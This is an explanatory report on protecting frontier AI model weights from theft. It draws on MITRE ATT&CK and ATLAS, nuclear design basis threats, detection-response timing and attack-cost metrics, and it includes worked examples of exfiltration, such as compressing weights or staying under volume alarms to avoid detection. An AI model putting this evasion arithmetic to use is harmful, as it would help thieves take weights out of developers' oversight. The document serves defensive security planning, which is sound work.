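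ATLAS includes techniques on weaker evidence than ATT&CK does. Since September 2025 it has graded each technique Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized, according to the evidence for its use. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines Feasible, the lowest grade, as shown to work in a research or academic setting. CyberDefenders describes the ATLAS case studies as real attacks on real systems. MITRE labels many of them exercises, in which researchers attacked a system to show that it was possible, so an analyst should check the label before treating a case as evidence of what thieves do.

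Some of the cases in ATLAS are real incidents that other methods could miss. Ray is open-source software for running AI jobs across many machines, and its default settings may leave it open to the internet without a login. Attackers exploited exposed Ray systems for at least seven months. The maintainers say that Ray is meant for protected networks and that the missing login is a design decision. Because they dispute that it is a flaw, some automated scans do not report it. An attack graph built from those scans would leave out the missing login, but an analyst working through ATLAS would find it.

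### From techniques to requirements

Checking all 706 ATT&CK entries against the four zones of a data centre would mean answering 2,824 questions. Analysts usually shorten the work by starting with the groups most likely to attack the company. They list the techniques those groups have used, mark where each could occur in the company's systems, and look for techniques that no control or alarm addresses. Each gap becomes a requirement or a recorded decision to accept the risk.

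Suppose the example developer's analyst picks 12 of the 178 groups, which together have used 90 techniques. Thirty of these apply only to systems the company doesn't have. Of the other 60, the company has a control or an alarm for 48 and neither for 12. The analyst first deals with gaps that lie on a path to the weights and that several of the groups could exploit.

There are no confirmed thefts of model weights on record, so the analyst has to choose the groups by analogy, perhaps picking ones that have taken source code from technology companies. Counting each group's techniques may not show which groups are most dangerous. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study for Anthropic, mapped a year of real attacks that used AI onto ATT&CK and found patterns that challenge the assumption that technical sophistication or a wide range of techniques shows how dangerous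 an attacker is.

Their work is the closest to a published mapping by a leading AI developer, but it covers attacks that use AI against others, not attacks on the developer. No leading developer appears to have published a mapping of attacks on its own systems. Developers have good reason not to, since a list of gaps would show a thief where to start. In 2023, IAPS similarly advised the owners of technique catalogues to consider limiting public access to them. It also called ATLAS a solid starting point with limited detail on the most advanced models, and asked for new tactics such as compromising a training pipeline.

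A company without the staff to map standard security practices to attacker techniques can use a published mapping. The *Blog Posts* of the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a MITRE centre that works with large companies, describe a mapping of the CIS safeguards, a widely used list of good practices, to ATT&CK techniques. A developer that already follows the list can use the mapping to see which techniques the list does not cover.

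### Three techniques at the example developer

Three ATT&CK techniques lie on the example developer's paths to the weights. The existing measures in this table are invented.

| Technique | What it means | Existing measure | What the measure misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid accounts | The attacker logs in with a real user's details | Password and a code sent by phone | A user deceived into giving up both |
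| Supply chain compromise | The attacker tampers with a product before the customer receives it | Check that updates carry the supplier's digital signature | A supplier whose signing system the attacker controls |
| Exfiltration over a web service | The attacker sends data to a legitimate online service | Daily volume alarm and a list of permitted destinations | The attacker's own account with a permitted service |

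For valid accounts, the obvious alarm flags unusual logins. If the 40 people with access to the weight store each log in five times a day, an alarm that wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 200 logins produces two false alarms a day, which someone can investigate. If 600 people each open training code files 20 times a day, the same alarm would produce 120 false alarms a day. The developer can therefore set a stricter requirement for the weight store, where every login must use a physical security key and a company machine, and a second person must investigate each flagged login within an hour. For the code, limiting who can open the sensitive files is more practical.

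Guarding against supply chain compromise can conflict with fixing known flaws promptly. The developer could wait 14 days before installing each update, in case other customers discover tampering first, but this would leave known flaws open during that time. It can avoid some of the conflict by requiring a named reviewer to approve any software from its three suppliers before it runs on a machine that can reach the weight store. A red team can test this requirement by starting with control of one supplier's software and trying to reach the store.

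The permitted destinations for the third technique might include a storage company that holds the developer's backups. A thief could open an account with the same company and send the weights there in small daily amounts to avoid the volume alarm. So the requirement is that machines holding the weights can send data only to the developer's own account at that company. Staff can test this by trying to send a dummy file to another account there. ATT&CK treats carrying data out on a drive as a different technique, so the analyst has to add a separate row for it.

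ATLAS also helps with the earlier problem of stray copies. Its Collection tactic lists software repositories, container registries, model repositories and object stores as common sources. A container registry stores packaged software ready to run. In one ATLAS exercise, researchers from the security company Trend Micro found over 8,000 private registries exposed to the internet by mistake, which held more than 1,000 different AI models. About 70 per cent of the registries also let strangers change their contents, so an attacker could have tampered with models as well as copied them. The example developer should search its own registries for weights before relying on the 40-person limit.

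### What coverage is worth in tests

The example developer has addressed 48 of 60 techniques, so it could report 80 per cent coverage. That figure counts every technique with some measure against it, however weak. Attackers can usually carry out a technique in several ways, and an alarm written for one may not detect the others. If each measure worked against only three in ten of the ways to carry out its technique, the developer would be protected against about 24 per cent of the ways across all 60 techniques.

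Two tests by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense support this concern. In one, the centre examined 144 detection rules that use Windows security logs and concluded that linking rules to techniques does not show the depth or quality of detection. In the other, it used the behaviour of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, and found that rules covering a high share of techniques can still miss some forms of a technique, be imprecise or be easy to evade. Both tests concern Windows, while AI training systems mostly run Linux, so the results are weak evidence of how well any particular AI developer would do. The general finding still deserves weight because it is awkward for MITRE, which publishes the catalogue.

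Defenders can write rules that detect behaviour instead of particular tools. Hutchins and colleagues distinguish simple indicators, such as an email address, from behavioural ones, which describe a pattern of activity. In the 2009 case, the attacker easily changed the sender's address, the subject and the encryption key, but kept the same back door. A rule that flags any program that reads the whole weight file and then opens an outside connection would be harder to evade than one that flags a known back door, although it would also flag some legitimate jobs.

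The developer can also test several forms of each technique before marking it as covered. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes MITRE's work on guides for imitating attacks on AI systems. The first scenarios concern deceptive instructions to an organisation's chatbot, so a developer worried about theft would have to write its own tests.

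### When layers fail together

IAPS recommends that AI developers use several independent measures for the most important kinds of protection. Suppose the example developer has an alarm at each of the last five stages of the kill chain, and each alarm detects half of all intruders. If the alarms are independent, an intruder escapes all five with probability 0.5^5, or about 3 per cent, so the developer detects about 97 per cent of intruders.

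Now suppose one administrator account controls all five alarms. Half of intruders steal it and switch the alarms off, and the alarms catch the rest. Each alarm still catches half of intruders, so testing any single alarm would give the same result as before. But the five together also catch only half, because they all miss the same intruders.

The effect is large even if intruders rarely steal that account. If one intruder in ten steals it, and the alarms are independent for the rest, the developer catches 0.9 × 0.969, or about 87 per cent, of intruders. A sixth alarm under the same account would raise this to 89 per cent, while halving the chance that an intruder steals the account would raise it to 92 per cent.

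Splitting control of the alarms works better still. If no account can silence more than one alarm, an intruder who steals one account still faces four alarms, which together catch 94 per cent of such intruders. The overall detection rate returns to about 97 per cent. A developer might therefore require that no single account can switch off, or change the records of, more than one of the five alarms. A red team can check this by taking over each administrator account in turn and counting the alarms it can silence.

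The layers also give less protection against an insider with access to the weights. Someone who already has a login and a reason to open the file does not need to break in or install anything, and so might face only the last alarm. In that case the chance of catching them is 50 per cent, even if all five alarms are independent, so the developer should not quote the 97 per cent figure for insiders.

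The catalogue can help an analyst find such shared weaknesses. In April 2026, MITRE split ATT&CK's old Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment. Stealth covers blending in while security tools keep running, and Defense Impairment covers disabling the tools, deleting logs or interfering with login checks (Positive Technologies, *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update*, 2026). For each Defense Impairment technique, the analyst can ask how many of the company's alarms it would silence at once.

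ATLAS had not adopted the change by its July release. Its Defense Evasion tactic still links to the ATT&CK identifier that now means Stealth, so an analyst who follows these links from ATLAS to ATT&CK would not reach Defense Impairment. MITRE's centre offers tools that list what changed between ATT&CK versions, and Bergeron (2025) recommends these tools for keeping such mappings up to date.

### Methods that nobody has recorded

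A catalogue of observed attacks is least complete for the attackers who are best at avoiding detection. If RAND's experts are right that most top-tier state attacks never become public, ATT&CK cannot include them. It is therefore more reliable for a developer aiming to stop OC1 to OC3 operations than for one facing OC4 or OC5.

The catalogues also change quickly. In September 2025, ATLAS had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques, 112 in total. By May 2026 it had about 170, so a developer that finished its mapping in the autumn would not have considered roughly a third of the entries in the May version. MITRE has responded by releasing ATLAS monthly and, as Cunningham and Dotter report, by publishing rapid reports after major AI security incidents. This shortens the delay between a method's discovery and its listing, but not the delay between a state's first use of a method and its discovery,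 which may last years.

Defenders of the catalogues have two better replies. First, ATLAS's Feasible grade includes techniques that researchers have shown to work before anyone has seen a thief use them. Second, an attacker with one secret method usually needs ordinary ones as well, as the 2009 emails showed. A state group with an unknown flaw may still have to log in to the weight store and move a terabyte out. The second reply weakens as the attacker's budget grows, because an OC5 operation could afford to replace every tool it has used before. It would still have to move the weights out, so a requirement on exfiltration is safer against such an attacker than one based on recognising its tools.

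ATT&CK mostly records what attackers do on computers, so it largely omits recruitment and physical entry. Physical access and human intelligence account for 12 of RAND's 38 attack vectors. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has tried to fill part of this gap with a public collection of techniques that insiders have used on company systems, along with observable facts about the people involved that put those actions in context. Many of the actions, such as compressing files, look innocent. An alarm triggered by file compression alone would be useless at an AI developer, where engineers compress files all day. The Center plans to use its insider data to work out which circumstances distinguish malicious uses from normal ones.

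Even a complete record of insiders' computer activity would start after the recruitment, but stage-based models can also describe events that happen away from computers. Hutchins and colleagues mention a seven-step US Army description of how terrorists plan attacks and a chain for roadside bombs that begins with funding. The example developer could write a similar list for recruitment and look for the earliest stage that anyone at the company could notice. That is probably the first approach to an employee, which may leave no trace on any company system. The developer would then require the 40 people who can read the weights to report, within two days, any outside offer for information about their work, and the security team could test this requirement with simulated approaches.

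## Design basis threats, from nuclear security to AI

MITRE's catalogues list what attackers have done, but each company still has to decide which attackers it must be able to stop. In nuclear security, the state records that decision in a *design basis threat*, a description of the adversary that a protected site must be able to defeat. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2021 guide, *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, applies the term to insiders and outsiders who might attempt theft or sabotage. The site's owner designs its protection against the adversary described, and evaluators use the same description to judge that protection.

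### What the statement lists

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates commercial reactors in the United States, has had design basis threats in its rules since 1979. Plants must defend against them "with high assurance". The current text, *Purpose and scope* in the Code of Federal Regulations, has one list for sabotage and a nearly identical one for theft of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. In both lists, the attackers have military training and are willing to kill or die. They may enter at several points at once, with automatic weapons, silencers, explosives and vehicles. An insider may help them by passing on information, or by disabling alarms and joining the fight. Both lists also include an internal threat, a bomb in a land vehicle or boat, and a cyber attack.

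The public text doesn't give the number of attackers or the size of the bomb. The NRC sends those details to plants in nonpublic orders, as the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, explained in *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006).

The regulation describes the armed assault in detail but covers hacking in three words, "A cyber attack". An AI developer would need more detail on hacking and less on armed assault. The IAEA's model statement, a form for states to fill in, has separate fields for an attacker's software tools, computing expertise and influence over suppliers. The table fills in part of this form for the example developer, using invented entries near the top of RAND's OC3 class.

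| Field | Choices in the IAEA's form | Example developer's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Theft, sabotage | Theft of the weights |
| Number of attackers | A number | 10 |
| Funding | Low or high | High: $1 million |
| Insider support | Active or passive, violent or non-violent | One active, non-violent insider |
| Software tools | Standard, malware, self-developed | All three |
| Influence over the supply chain | Yes or no | Yes, through one supplier |
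| Persistence | Long-term or repeated attacks | Repeated attacks over six months |

The IAEA warns against combining the most extreme attributes of different attackers, because the combination has to be one that could occur. The attacker in the table could be a crime syndicate that has recruited an employee.

### Who writes it

The state names a lead authority, which collects information from intelligence agencies, police, the armed forces and nuclear site operators. The authority first writes a national assessment of every credible threat. It then turns this into a design basis threat by selecting the relevant adversaries, grouping their attributes into types, adjusting them for policy reasons, fitting them to the site and finalizing the text after receiving comments.

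The IAEA tells the authority to ignore a site's existing defences when judging what an adversary could do. Otherwise the statement might leave out an attacker because a defence already stops it, and an operator might later remove that defence because the statement doesn't include the attacker. The example developer could make this mistake by leaving bribed employees out of its statement because it already blocks copying to drives. A manager could then remove the block without contradicting the statement. The IAEA also advises caution about excluding a highly capable adversary only because it seems to lack a motive.

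Policy adjustments usually make the assumed adversary in a design basis threat stronger when they reflect caution about gaps in the intelligence, but may make it weaker when they weigh costs against benefits.

The regulator gives the finished statement to operators, who write attack scenarios, design their own defences and submit a security plan. This is a *performance-based* approach, because the operator can choose any measures that work. For less dangerous material, the state may prefer a *prescriptive* approach, in which the regulator keeps the threat information to itself and issues a list of measures. RAND's security levels are closer to the prescriptive approach, since their benchmarks list the measures a company should adopt.

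### Attackers above the line

A design basis threat deliberately leaves out the strongest attackers. The state sets a level of capability above which it takes the main responsibility for responding, because an operator may not have the means. The operator may still have to help.

US nuclear plants do not have to protect themselves against an "enemy of the United States", including a foreign government. According to NRC officials, the exemption dates from 1967 and addressed a possible Cuban attack on a plant in Florida. When the NRC revised its design basis threat in 2003, it did not use the exemption to excuse plants from defending against al Qaeda. But it said that private guards could not reasonably be expected to stop every threat, such as attacks from the air.

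A rule for AI developers that copied this exemption would excuse them from defending against the attackers who worry security specialists most. The government would be responsible for stopping the state hackers who could spend 180 days moving the example developer's weights. But while a government can intercept an aircraft without entering the plant, it would probably need to see inside the company's network to catch a hacker. A statement for AI developers would therefore have to set out what the government does about stronger attackers and what access it gets in return. Otherwise, no one would be clearly responsible for stopping an OC4 operation.

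### Detection, delay and response

The operator also has to check whether its defences would stop the adversary described in the statement. The IAEA asks for attack scenarios that give the likely routes, the time an attacker needs to get past each barrier and the chance of detection along the way. Security engineers can map the routes in an *adversary sequence diagram*, which shows the layers between the outside and the target and the ways through each one. The diagram is meant for comparing how long the attacker needs with how long the responders need, unlike the attack trees in the earlier section.

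For each route, the engineers calculate the effectiveness of the defence as

*P*(E) = *P*(I) × *P*(N).

*P*(I) is the probability of *interruption*, meaning that responders arrive before the attacker finishes. *P*(N) is the probability of *neutralization*, meaning that responders who arrive in time stop the attacker. Even excellent guards provide no protection on a route without sensors, because nobody alerts them.

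Delaying an intruder helps only after detection, because the guards do not set out until then. Suppose a thief needs 10 minutes to cut through a fence and 20 minutes to open a vault, and guards take 15 minutes to arrive. If a sensor on the fence detects the first cut, the guards arrive with 15 minutes to spare. If the only sensor is on the vault door and detects the first blow, they have 5 minutes to spare. If it is inside the vault, they arrive too late. A fence that took an hour to cut would make no difference in the last two cases.

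The same calculation works for the example developer's weights. At 100 megabits a second, transferring 1 terabyte takes about 22 hours, and the 50-gigabyte alarm goes off after 67 minutes. If staff needed six hours to confirm an alarm and cut the link, they would cut it about seven hours into the transfer, after roughly a third of the file had been copied. If the thief could shrink the data tenfold, the whole transfer would take 2.2 hours, and both this response and the four-hour response in the earlier requirement would come too late.

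*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* estimates that a thief could compress a model's weights 16 to 100 times with little loss of quality, though it demonstrates the 16-fold figure only on a small model. With 16-fold compression, the example developer's file would take 83 minutes to leave, and the alarm would go off 17 minutes before the transfer finished. With 100-fold compression, the file would be 10 gigabytes and would leave in 13 minutes without setting off the alarm.

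Earlier chances to detect the intruder also count if they leave enough time to respond. Suppose a remote intruder needs 48 hours to get from a first foothold in the network to the weight store, and then sends the file at full speed. The table's detection probabilities are invented.

| Where detection can happen | Chance of detection | Time left, full-size file | Time left, file shrunk tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
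| First foothold in the network | 0.3 | 70 hours | 50 hours |
| Opening the weight store | 0.5 | 22 hours | 2.2 hours |
| Alarm on outgoing volume | 0.9 | 21 hours | 1.1 hours |

For the full-size file, detection at any of the three points leaves responders more than six hours. If the detections are independent, the chance of interruption is 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 96.5 per cent. If responders who act in time succeed nine times in ten, the defence is about 87 per cent effective. For the smaller file, with the same detectors, only detection at the foothold comes early enough, so the chance of interruption falls to 30 per cent and effectiveness to 27 per cent.

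A thief who stays below the alarm threshold faces only the first two chances of detection, which gives a 65 per cent chance of interruption for either file size. Going slowly is the thief's better option for the full-size file, but going fast is better for the smaller one, so a developer that has prepared only for slow thefts may fail to stop a fast one.

The developer could cut its response time to one hour. The alarm on outgoing volume would then leave just enough time against a tenfold reduction, but not against a 16-fold one. The developer could also cap the weight store's outgoing traffic at 10 megabits a second, which would bring the smaller file's transfer time back up to 22 hours. A login step that delayed the intruder for another day before they reached the store would not help in this example, because staff who detected the foothold already had time to act, and the extra day would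 end before the later detectors had anything to detect.

Nuclear plants have to keep attackers from destroying or disabling vital equipment, but responders do not necessarily have to catch the attackers. The NRC's commissioners supported clarifying that plants need not "defeat" an attack, because that might require tactics the law denies to private guards. Similarly, the example developer's responders succeed if no usable copy of the weights gets out, even if the intruder is still somewhere in the network.

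### Mock attacks

The NRC has run mock attacks on power plants since 1991, according to its *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*. In 2006, GAO described a typical inspection as three exercises over three days, in which a professional team tried to reach a set of equipment whose destruction would release radioactive material. Both sides used laser equipment to simulate weapons. The exercises did not directly test local police or other outside help.

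The NRC rates an exercise *ineffective* when the attackers destroy or compromise every component of the chosen target in simulation. In 2025, it carried out 33 exercises in 18 inspections and rated 30 effective, one marginal and two ineffective. Three more were cancelled. A few exercises are weak evidence of how secure a single site is, because a plant that would lose one attack in five would still win three independent exercises in a row about half the time.

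In a mock attack, the attacking team may use only the number of attackers, weapons and tactics in the design basis threat, so the exercise cannot show that the design basis threat is too weak. By 2006, the NRC had approved stronger mock attacks for plants that had clearly won their first two exercises, but only if the plants volunteered.

Advance knowledge can also spoil an exercise. GAO staff observed one in which a lapse in protecting the planned scenario may have helped the guards perform better.

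Another dispute is over who should run the test. Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, reports that 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998 failed to stop the mock attackers, and that about 5 to 10 per cent of plants now fail each year. He also reports that in April 2026 the commissioners decided that by 2028 plants would take over running the exercises from the NRC, which would observe. Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and has long campaigned for stricter nuclear security. He worries that a plant running its own exercise has many chances to tilt it in favour of its guards.

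An AI developer that hires and briefs its own red team has the same conflict of interest. Its testers also usually cannot work for six months, as the attacker in its statement may. To make up for the shorter time, the example developer could start the testers with a foothold in the network, one insider's account, or control of one supplier's software, and have someone outside the security team choose which. The testers would stay within the limits in the statement, and the developer would measure how long its staff took to detect them and cut the link.

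### How industry comment changed the US statement

After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC's threat specialists drafted a stronger design basis threat. In January 2003 they sent it to plant owners, the Nuclear Energy Institute (the industry's lobbying group), other federal agencies and state governments. When GAO examined the revision for Congress, it called the process generally logical and well defined. The number of attackers in the revised threat generally followed the specialists' recommendation, which they had based on the size of known terrorist cells.

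Other parts changed after industry objected. The institute argued that a vehicle bomb of the proposed size was unlikely, that the authorities would probably detect it and that some sites lacked the land to keep it far enough away. The specialists reduced the bomb to the size the institute had suggested. They also dropped several weapons the institute had opposed, partly because of cost. The institute estimated that defending against one of these weapons would cost each site $1 million to $7 million at first and up to $2 million a year afterwards.

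The specialists rejected some objections, keeping a violent insider and one weapon that terrorists had used widely since the 1970s. The commissioners then removed that weapon and another, although the intelligence case for including them was strong. They also reduced the weight each attacker could carry and allowed plants to use background checks, drug testing and similar measures to lower the likelihood of an active insider.

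NRC officials told GAO that the specialists' changes came from further analysis of intelligence and of which defences were reasonable. GAO did not establish that industry pressure had caused the changes. But it concluded that the process created the "appearance" that the threat had been adjusted to what the industry thought it could afford, because the NRC, to save time, had the same specialists analyse intelligence and collect comments simultaneously. Brian, testifying to Congress for the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, described "inappropriate influence". GAO's wording is better supported, because GAO reviewed the commissioners' voting records and interviewed three of them without finding direct proof of such influence.

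GAO accepted that the commissioners could consider what private guards can reasonably handle, but objected that they had no explicit criteria for doing so, which made their decisions hard to review. NRC officials replied that detailed criteria would reduce the commissioners' discretion. The Department of Energy used similar intelligence on attackers' numbers and vehicle bombs for its own sites, yet its design basis threat included weapons that the NRC's did not, so judgements about what was reasonable shaped both documents.

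In a later update, GAO reported that the threat specialists would give senior managers their initial assessment before handling any comments, and that another branch would evaluate those comments first. An AI developer writing its own statement could adopt a similar rule. Its security staff would describe the attacker, and executives would record each change they made and the reason for it. If they cut the attacker's assumed patience from six months to one because long-term monitoring was too expensive, the record would show that they based the change on cost rather than on evidence about attackers.

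### Where the comparison with nuclear sites fails

Nuclear sites keep accounts of their material, so a theft that the guards miss may show up later as a shortage. Copying a file removes nothing, so the example developer has to detect the theft as it happens.

Hacking also plays a smaller part in nuclear theft than in the theft of model weights. The IAEA considers it very unlikely that a cyber attack alone could remove nuclear material, although one could disable alarms for thieves who enter the building. An attacker can steal model weights over the same network used to break in, so an AI developer can't treat hacking only as support for a physical raid.

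The NRC's specialists limited the number of attackers partly because a larger group would be more likely to attract attention before it could strike inside the United States. Hackers abroad do not face that constraint, so a hundred people could attack the example developer's network without any of them crossing a border.

Hackers can also try again after a failure, which a defeated armed group usually cannot. If the developer's 87 per cent effectiveness applied to each of ten independent attempts, the developer would have about a one in four chance of stopping them all.

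The nearest online equivalent to a guard confronting an intruder is cutting the link or disabling an account. This takes seconds and, unlike an armed response, puts nobody's life at risk. However, it may also cut off paying customers, so staff may spend much of the six-hour response making sure that the alarm is real. The developer could shorten the response by authorising the person on duty to disconnect the weight store without asking a manager, and by keeping the store's connection separate from the one that serves customers.

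Guards still matter when the thief is in the building. An employee copying the terabyte to a drive at 500 megabytes a second needs about 33 minutes, so a six-hour response would come too late. The developer would have to prevent the copying or find the drive before the employee leaves, and the nuclear method applies to that task almost unchanged.

Regulation also moves more slowly than the technology. The NRC issued its stronger statement in April 2003 and gave plants until October 2004 to adapt, just over three years after the September 2001 attacks. The public version of the rule followed in NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007). The commissioners also wanted a period of "regulatory stability" so that plants could adjust. That is understandable for sites that have to build barriers and hire guards, but in three years a tenfold improvement in compression could make an AI developer's response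 time too slow.

The IAEA suggests reviewing statements about every 12 to 18 months and setting threat levels in advance, with extra measures that operators adopt when the level rises. For the example developer, a raised level might mean capping the weight store's outgoing traffic and having someone on duty all night. Governments could order these measures within a day, without rewriting the statement.

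### Whether governments should write one for AI developers

One argument for an official statement is that it would specify which attacker the defence must stop, which lists of good practice leave open. It would also give every developer the same target, so a company that spent more on security would not be at a disadvantage to one that had chosen a weaker attacker. Developers could still choose their own measures. The IAEA advises states to consider a design basis threat where an attack would have severe consequences, and even for lesser consequences where the threat information is too uncertain. For the most capable AI models, the consequences are arguably severe and the threat information too uncertain. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) includes protection against nation-states in the strictest regime it outlines.

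The nuclear example also shows that such a statement can change what companies do. GAO saw substantial improvements at the plants it visited after the 2003 revision. The industry reported that plants spent more than $1.2 billion on security after September 2001, or about $18 million per site. That total includes spending on other security orders, so it is only a rough guide to what the revised statement cost.

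That expense is also an argument against the approach. The IAEA acknowledges that a performance-based approach needs more resources and expertise from both the regulator and the operator, and a small AI company may lack the money and staff to turn a description of an attacker into a working defence. A list of required measures would be easier for it to follow. The detailed threat statement would also have to stay secret, so customers and independent researchers could not judge whether it was strong enough. If the government described the wrong attacker, every developer's defences would be designed around the same mistake.

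These objections are weaker if a design basis threat applies only where the damage would be greatest. The IAEA allows a combined approach, so a government could write a design basis threat for the weights of the most capable models and issue a list of measures for everything else. It would still have to decide how strong an attacker a private company should have to defend against alone. Developers could probably meet a requirement set at OC3, but the government would then have to do much more itself against state hackers. If the requirement were set at OC4, developers would bear the costs that RAND's experts disagreed about most.

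The example developer could fill in the IAEA's form without waiting for a government, but it would lack a state's intelligence. It would also face a worse version of the NRC's difficulty, because the same company would describe the attacker and pay to stop it. An outside reviewer with the authority to reject changes to the statement would help with this conflict of interest, but not with the missing intelligence.

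## The cost of a successful attack as a measure of security

A design basis threat starts from the attacker, but an analyst can also start from the defence and estimate the money, time and skill an attacker would need to succeed, known as the system's *work factor*. Safe makers have long used a similar measure. Bellevue University's *Is it time of Security Rating of Software and Systems?* describes how Underwriters Laboratories, a US testing body, rates safes partly by how long they must withstand a burglary attempt, and suggests rating software in the same way.

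### From work factor to the cost to break

Gregg Schudel and Bradley Wood applied the idea to computer systems in *Adversary Work Factor as a Metric for Information Assurance*, a September 2000 workshop paper according to dblp's bibliographic listing *NSPW 2000*. They hypothesised that analysts could measure work factor and use it to find the relative strengths and weaknesses of complex systems, and they developed a way to observe and report work factor.

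Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, expressed work factor as a price. He defined a system's *cost to break* as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. Cryptographers already judged codes by what it would cost an attacker to break them with the cheapest equipment and best known methods. Schechter wanted a figure that software companies could advertise, because buyers could not tell which products were secure.

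Schechter proposed measuring a product's cost to break by offering to buy flaws in it. If a company offers $50,000 for a working attack on a rival's product and someone sells it one, that product's cost to break is at most $50,000, because a criminal could have bought the same attack. If the company offers $50,000 for every flaw in its own product and fixes each one until the reports stop, he argued, that product's cost to break is at least $50,000. To avoid overpaying, the company can start with a small reward and raise it slowly.

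The upper limit on the cost of an attack is more reliable than the lower one. A sale proves that someone could break the product for that price, while a lack of reports may only mean that nobody skilled was looking, or that those who found a flaw preferred to keep it rather than claim the reward, as a foreign agency's staff would. Rewards for software flaws also don't measure the price of a bribe.

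Schechter's figure is an *expected* cost, so it includes the money an attacker loses on failed attempts. The example developer's attack tree gave the cost of one complete attempt. Suppose a remote intruder stops paying when a step fails and can then start again with the same chances. The intruder pays $50,000 for the foothold in every attempt, $300,000 more in the 60 per cent of attempts that get one, and $100,000 for exfiltration in the 18 per cent that reach the store. The average attempt costs $248,000 and 7.2 per cent succeed, so each success costs about $3.4 million on average.

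| Path | One complete attempt | Average cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| Remote intrusion | $450,000 | $3.4 million |
| Insider | $500,000 | $5.3 million |
| Supplier | $400,000 | $3.6 million |

The supplier path costs the least to attempt, but remote intrusion is the cheapest way to succeed. A thief with $1 million could afford to attempt any of the paths but would usually fail, so the claim that "it costs $1 million to steal the weights" could be true or false depending on whether it refers to the cost of an attempt or the cost of a success.

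### Money, time, skill and exposure

Sandia's *Red Team Metrics v1.0* (2008), a set of training slides from a US national laboratory, calls money a "resource multiplier". An attacker has to turn money into people, tools or time, and can spend it badly. The slides therefore list time, stealth and willingness to take risks separately from team size, skill, tools and insider access. ISO/IEC 15408, an international standard for evaluating security products, uses a related measure called *attack potential*. Its factors, according to *Model the System from Adversary Viewpoint* (2014), include the attacker's expertise and the *window of opportunity*, meaning how much access the attack needs. The defender has more chances to notice an attack that needs a lot of access.

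Attackers value money and time differently, so they can rank the same attack paths differently. Suppose one path costs $200,000 and takes nine months, and another costs $500,000 and takes one month. An attacker who is in no hurry would prefer the first. For a rival company that loses $50,000 for every month it waits, the total cost would be $650,000 for the slow path and $550,000 for the fast one. The same problem arises in cryptography. *GAUGE* (2026) treats the effort of breaking a code as a profile that depends on how the attacker's computing resources are priced, and finds cases in which the ranking reverses.

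The risk of exposure is the hardest of the four to price. Schechter and a colleague attempted it for thieves who use one unknown software flaw against a series of victims. The model in Schechter and Smith's *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* gives the value of the flaw to the thief as

(*sL* − *cF*) / *d*,

where *s* is the chance that a theft succeeds, *L* is what the thief gains, *c* is the chance of conviction, *F* is the punishment in money terms, and *d* is the chance that each use exposes the flaw and leads to a fix. If *L* is $2 million, *s* is 0.5, *c* is 0.02, *F* is $5 million and *d* is 0.1, each theft is worth $900,000 on average and the flaw is worth $9 million. Doubling *d* halves the flaw's value, even if nobody ever catches the thief.

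An attacker who spent $3 million finding a flaw would lose money by using it against any one of these victims but profit by using it against all of them. A company is therefore not safe just because attacking it would cost more than a thief could take from it. The model assumes that attackers avoid losing money, so it fits criminals better than governments.

### Pricing a path with a red team

Red team exercises can replace some of the guessed attack costs with measurements. *Testing a collaborative DDoS defense in a red team/blue team exercise* describes such exercises as invaluable but very expensive and therefore rare, which explains why few of these measurements exist. The exercise it reports tested a defence against floods of internet traffic and ran from October 2002 to May 2003.

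The developer first decides which asset, attacker and methods the test covers. It should fix known weaknesses before the test, or it will pay testers to find them again. *Red Teaming for Program Managers*, another Sandia guide, lists known security problems among the reasons not to use a red team.

The developer then chooses where the testers start. Suppose the example developer gives five testers a foothold in its network so they can spend their time on the later steps. The total cost of the attack still has to include getting a foothold, so the developer asks three outside specialists to estimate that cost and uses the middle estimate, $30,000. The testers log their hours and purchases for each step, including dead ends. The developer values their time at $200 an hour, roughly what it would pay to hire them. The following results are invented.

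| Step | Hours | Tools and services | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get a foothold | Not tested | Not tested | $30,000 |
| Reach the weight store | 900 | $60,000 | $240,000 |
| Move the dummy file out | 300 | $10,000 | $70,000 |
| Total | 1,200 | $70,000 | $340,000 |

A real thief works under different conditions, so the developer has to adjust the total. The testers had a network diagram that would have taken an outsider perhaps 200 hours to piece together, which adds $40,000. A thief also needs untraceable servers and payments, which adds $20,000.

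Other adjustments lower the price. The testers could not threaten staff, break into their homes or attack their personal accounts. *Information Assurance Assessments* (Whetstone, 2011) describes a similar restriction in US military exercises, where the ground rules typically prevented cyber attacks disruptive enough to distract from the training. If the testers believe that access to an engineer's home computer would have saved them 500 hours, the developer subtracts $100,000. The adjusted total is $300,000, a third less than the guess in the tree for remote intrusion, which makes this path cheaper to try than the supplier path.

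These adjustments are opinions, and they total $160,000 when increases and decreases are added rather than offset, about half of the measured total. Sandia advises asking several experts and comparing their answers with actual attacks where possible. The developer should therefore publish the measured figure and each adjustment separately, so that a reviewer can reject one adjustment without discarding the rest.

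### Setting a minimum price

A developer can turn the cost of an attack into a security requirement by setting a minimum for the cheapest path, such as "no path to a full copy of the weights costs less than $1 million". The cheapest path matters because attackers look for it. Sandia's slides give the example of timing how long it takes to pick the lock on the front door while also recording that the back door has no lock.

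The minimum cost of a successful attack that a developer should require depends on the thief, as does the ranking of assets. The developer could set the minimum at $1 million because that is the most an OC3 operation can spend. It could instead base the minimum on what the attacker would gain. Schechter suggests that a system nobody can break for less than $1,000 is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief who wants money. A rival that stole the example developer's weights could save up to the $100 million that training cost, so by the same reasoning the minimum would have to be far above $1 million.

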